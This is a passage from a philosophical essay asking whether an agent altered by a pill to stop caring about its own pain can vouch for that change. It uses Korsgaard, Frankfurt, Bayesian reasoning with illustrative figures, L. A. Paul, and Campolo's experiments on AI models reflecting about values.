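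On Korsgaard's account, an agent scrutinizes its impulses as they arise. Before the pill, a burnt hand would have made the nurse want a painkiller, and the nurse could have asked whether to take one. The altered nurse has no such impulse to examine. It can sincerely endorse being someone who looks after others, and approve of every motive it still has, without ever considering the one it lost.

Korsgaard admits that this part of her argument doesn't determine which identity a person should have, since an egoist has one too. She therefore adds that people need some practical identity because they are human, so anyone who takes their own reasons seriously has to value humanity, including their own. If this argument works, the altered agent can't consistently treat itself as worthless. It is less clear that valuing its own humanity would require it to take a painkiller.

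Korsgaard also uses an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein that helps explain why the nurse's approval can't settle whether the change was good. Suppose someone invents a word for a private sensation, and her only rule is to use the word whenever she feels like it. She can never use it incorrectly, so it makes no sense to say she uses it correctly. Korsgaard concludes that reasons, like meanings, can't be private in this way. Similarly, if a pill reliably made people approve of having taken it, and "good" just meant that they approved, taking it could never be a mistake.

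### Wholehearted about anything

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, argues that a desire doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to act. The person still has to decide whether to accept the desire as their own. He imagines having a sudden, inexplicable desire to kill his beloved son. The desire horrifies him, and he thinks it gives him no reason to kill him, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. When someone accepts the desires that move her and has no conflicting wish to be moved by different ones, she is *wholehearted*. Frankfurt thinks she then has as much freedom as anyone could hope for.

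Frankfurt doesn't think it matters how the agent became wholehearted. He thinks it is enough that people take responsibility for their characters now, whereas Aristotle held that they are responsible partly because they helped to form them. Outside causes or chance could produce a wholehearted person, so presumably a pill could too.

But Frankfurt doesn't claim that wholehearted people are good. He calls the unity of their motives "purely structural", meaning that it implies nothing about what they want. He also discusses Spinoza's view that the highest good is a kind of acceptance of oneself, and grants that this acceptance can coexist with terrible suffering, as it does in the altered nurse. Metapsychology's review of Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love* quotes his view that someone can love, and love himself, while being "dreadfully and irredeemably wicked". In Susan Wolf's example, JoJo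 grows up admiring his father, a brutal dictator, and adopts his values. JoJo could be completely wholehearted about them.

Frankfurt also denies that anything is important in itself. Something is important only if it makes an important difference, but then we need to know what makes that difference important, and so on. He thinks the only way to stop this regress is to appeal to what people actually care about. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health. By the same reasoning, the nurse's burn is important to the nurse only if it affects something the nurse cares about, such as its work.

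If Frankfurt is right, the nurse isn't mistaken about its own suffering, so its approval can't be evidence that it is right. Parfit and others who think agony is bad whatever anyone cares about will still want to know whether the change was good, and so will a hospital that only cares whether the nurse has become better or worse at its job. They need to treat the nurse's approval as testimony about whether the change was good.

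### How much the approval is worth

A witness's approval is evidence that a change was good only if the witness is more likely to approve of good changes than bad ones. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation:

odds after approval = odds before × (chance of approval if good ÷ chance of approval if bad)

Suppose that before hearing from anyone, the colleague thinks the pill is equally likely to have been good or bad, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the altered agent has a 95% chance of approving in either case. After it approves, the odds are 1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.95), which is still 1 to 1, so she has learnt nothing from its approval about whether the pill was good.

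The agent could plausibly approve of a bad change quite readily. If the pill also weakened the agent's concern for patients, the agent would mind less about having become less kind. If the change was bad because the agent now suffers much more, the agent wouldn't object, because it no longer cares about its own suffering.

The earlier agent's judgment is more promising as evidence. If the agent knew the facts, it might approve of 80% of good changes and 30% of bad ones. Its approval would raise the probability that the change was good from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%.

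The table adds two variations. The percentages are all invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Witness | Approves if good | Approves if bad | Chance it was good after approval | Chance it was good after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered agent | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Altered agent that notices some bad changes | 97% | 90% | 52% | 23% |
| Earlier agent | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Earlier agent that dislikes change | 40% | 15% | 73% | 41% |

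An altered agent might notice some bad changes. If the pill left the nurse's concern for patients intact but made it too clumsy to help them, it would probably be upset. The colleague would still learn very little from its approval but a lot from its regret, because regret is rare and more than three times as likely after a bad change. So she should keep asking the nurse how it feels about the pill, and pay more attention if it ever says taking it was a mistake.

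### The earlier agent's bias

The earlier agent may be biased towards what it already is. Psychologists tested whether people would change their own preferences by asking them to imagine choosing between petting a puppy for five minutes and having a mildly painful electric shock. When a button would make petting the puppy more enjoyable, 71% said they would press it. In another group, the button would make the shock more pleasant than petting the puppy, and only 48% (31 of 64) said they would press it. If people cared only about how much they would enjoy the next five minutes, nearly everyone in that group should have said yes.

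In a further experiment, people could use a device to become more intelligent but less happy, or happier but less intelligent. About half chose to stay as they were. One explained, "I am the way I am for a reason." The choices were imaginary, and some people may just have distrusted the device, but the results suggest that people value their present preferences partly because they already have them.

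The last row of the table shows how such a bias would affect the earlier agent's testimony. An agent that dislikes change approves of half as many good changes as it would without the bias, and half as many bad ones. Its approval is therefore equally strong evidence that a change is good, but its refusal is much weaker evidence that a change is bad, because it often refuses good changes too. The colleague can take a reluctant agent's approval of the pill seriously, but its refusal may only reflect attachment to its old self.

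The earlier agent can check for this bias by reversing the choice. It could imagine that it had never cared about its own suffering, and that a doctor offered it a pill that would make it start. If it would refuse that pill too, it probably favours whichever state it is in. If it would accept, it has a better reason to keep its self-concern, such as the belief that someone should look after its burns.

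A more serious problem is that the earlier agent's values may be bad. A cruel man would probably refuse a pill that made him kind, and we wouldn't take his refusal as evidence against kindness. The figures of 80% and 30% depend on the earlier agent already caring about roughly the right things. An impartial critic might say that the earlier agent cares too much about itself, which is what the pill is meant to correct. The earlier agent's judgement of the pill would then be biased in the opposite direction from the altered agent's.

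### A psychopath who wants a cure

Eliezer Yudkowsky once suggested that even a psychopath shares a moral point of view with other people if he would take a pill to cure himself once fully informed. Yudkowsky added that he would take such a pill himself if he learnt that brain damage had weakened his ability to care about others.

Approval is most persuasive when it comes before the change. A cured psychopath would almost certainly be glad of the cure, for the same reason that the altered nurse is glad of its pill. It would be more surprising if he wanted the cure beforehand, while he still felt little for anyone, because he would have to be judging his own motives by a standard they don't meet.

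The altered nurse might do something similar. If it still judges its own pain to be bad, it could see its lack of self-concern as a defect and agree to take an antidote, even though it feels no wish for relief. If it thinks its pain doesn't matter, it will see nothing to fix. To learn which view the nurse holds, a colleague could offer the antidote at a time when taking it wouldn't inconvenience any patients.

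One commenter objected that Yudkowsky was treating psychopaths as a separate, defective category, when people differ by degrees in how much they care about others. The commenter asked whether Yudkowsky would also tell a gay man that he would take a pill to change his orientation if he were fully informed. Plenty of gay people would refuse, and their refusal wouldn't mean they were defective or badly informed.

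The objection shows that people who call a treatment a "cure" may be assuming what they need to prove. We need some other reason to think someone has a defect before we can count his refusal as a symptom. In the psychopath's case, we can point to the people he hurts. The altered nurse may hurt nobody except itself, so critics who call it damaged have to argue that its own suffering matters too. Even if the nurse were perfectly consistent, that would not prove the critics wrong, because Sharon Street's man who ignores pain on Tuesdays can also be consistent.

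### Choosing new preferences

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul raises two problems for anyone deciding whether to become a different sort of person. They may not know what their new life will be like, and the change may alter the preferences they are using to decide.

People can sometimes predict what an experience will be like without having had it. Someone who has eaten red, green and purple grapes can make a good guess about a yellow one. Paul's example of a harder case is durian, a strong-smelling fruit whose taste people find almost impossible to describe. The pill is more like durian, because the earlier agent has never been in severe pain without caring. It has sometimes ignored pain for the sake of something more important, but it still wanted the pain to stop.

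The change in preferences would still be a problem even if the agent knew exactly what to expect. Imagine an artist whose father wants her to become a lawyer. She finds the thought of lawyers' dinner parties dreary, but she knows she would enjoy them if she became a lawyer. She can judge the parties by her present tastes or by the ones she would acquire.

Richard Pettigrew proposes that she give some weight to each. If α is the weight on her present preferences, a simple version of this is

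value of the new life = α × its value by present preferences + (1 − α) × its value by new preferences.

When α is 1, the artist never has a reason to do something just because she would come to love it. When α is 0, her present preferences don't count, and she should accept any change that leaves someone sufficiently pleased. That could include letting someone grind her to a pulp and build a happier person from it. Most people would refuse, because they wouldn't be the ones enjoying the result.

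Something in between seems more sensible, but Paul points out that the artist must choose α before the change, so her present self still decides how much her future self counts. The lawyer she might become could choose a different value. In the earlier example where the pill cut the agent's helpfulness by 16%, weighting both agents equally would produce an exact tie, and weighting either one slightly more would break it.

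Paul suggests that people can choose partly by whether they want to discover what a new life is like. Such curiosity might be a good reason to try durian, or to take a pill that wore off, but it is a poor reason to take a permanent pill that could leave the agent in untreated pain for decades.

### Could reflection correct the agent?

The altered agent's approval is worthless as evidence only if its new motives determine what it will conclude. Michele Campolo, who researches artificial agents that would act on something like human moral reasoning, is more optimistic about where reflection leads. He starts with what Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them moves it. Animals and very young children are examples. Campolo argues that some wantons could reason their way to morality:

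1. Several forces move a wanton, including reflexes, habits, emotions and its sense of what is worth doing.
2. It learns to reason because reasoning is useful, and this improves its sense of what is worth doing. A hungry animal searching a maze for food might stop to drink when it comes across water.
3. If its reasoning becomes general enough, it starts to think about itself. It notices that other forces also move it and that it could be wrong about what is worth doing.
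4. It comes to prefer acting on what seems most worth doing, according to the most reliable way of working this out. It now cares which motive moves it, so it is no longer a wanton.
5. Given enough knowledge and reflection, it concludes that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing, and acts accordingly.

If Campolo is right, the agent may change its mind about its own suffering even after taking the pill. An agent that reasoned in this way would consider whether extreme suffering is bad no matter who has it, and would have to include its own. It might start taking painkillers because it judged that it should. If it still approved of ignoring its burns after years of thought, that would be better evidence that the change was good than its approval the morning after it took the pill.

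The argument depends heavily on the fifth step, which Campolo assumes here and defends elsewhere. The fourth step is also partly a guess about what such an agent would find sensible. Campolo replies that the account need only be approximately right to be useful, and that it describes how some people, especially moral philosophers, develop.

A critic of Campolo's related work doubts that agents with very different starting points would reach the same conclusions, since psychopaths who learn more about other people's feelings might just become better at manipulating them. Campolo expects some convergence but says he doesn't know how much, and wants to find out by experiment. The altered agent should need to change less than a psychopath, because it already thinks everyone else's suffering matters.

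Campolo has tried part of his method on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. He asked it to argue both for and against the view that some things really matter, reach a conclusion, and write instructions that would make a model act on that conclusion. One of the model's arguments was about a being that suffers intensely but whose brain has been rewired so that it sincerely says it doesn't mind. The model wrote that it is "far from obvious that this being is fine".

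That is close to Parfit's view of the altered agent, but the model could have picked it up from philosophers' writing or from the values that its developer, Anthropic, trained into it. Campolo recognises this problem and would like to repeat the exercise with a model whose training left out ethics and politics. Anthropic likewise says in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that it does not treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it shapes that endorsement.

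Campolo would let a model revise itself until further revisions made little difference. Stopping there is sensible, but this stability doesn't show that the result is good. The altered agent is also stable if it sees no reason to take an antidote, as is a cruel man who likes being cruel.

### Getting a second opinion

The colleague could insist that the agent approve of the change both before and after it. If we use the figures for an altered agent that notices some bad changes, and assume that the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, approval afterwards would raise the probability that the change was good only from 73% to 74%, while regret would lower it to 44%. So asking again is worthwhile mainly because the agent might regret the change, but if the pill is permanent, it would be too late to undo it.

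The year-long version of the pill would let a colleague compare the nurse's conduct before and during it, and would also provide a better witness to the change. Once the pill wore off, the agent would have its old values back and would remember living without self-concern, which would largely solve Paul's problem of not knowing what to expect. The pill would have to wear off automatically, because an agent that had to take an antidote might see little reason to do so and put it off indefinitely.

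The restored agent wouldn't be an ideal judge either. It might struggle to remember how bad a pain was if it hadn't cared about the pain at the time, and it might have grown used to its colleagues' gratitude. A good year also wouldn't rule out a slow loss of concern for others over the next twenty years. But if the agent looked back on the year, including its scars, and still wanted the permanent pill, its approval would be much harder to dismiss than that of an agent still under the pill's influence.

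Other people could judge the change too, as long as they don't benefit from the nurse's self-neglect. The nurse's patients get more attention and the manager gets someone to cover the worst shifts, so both have an interest in approving. Colleagues who have taken the same pill would be no better as judges. If each of them had a 95% chance of approving whether the change was good or bad, ten approvals would not change the odds that it was good. A friend who cares about both the nurse and the patients would be a more useful judge.

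The hospital could also ignore everyone's opinions and rely on records of how the nurse treats its patients. The records would show a loss of kindness that the nurse might not notice or mind.

But such records leave out the nurse's suffering, just as the nurse does. If it helped its patients slightly more while suffering a great deal more, the records would show only an improvement. The hospital would need to keep a pain chart for the nurse as well. The nurse could fill in the scores accurately, but someone else would have to decide when they were too high.
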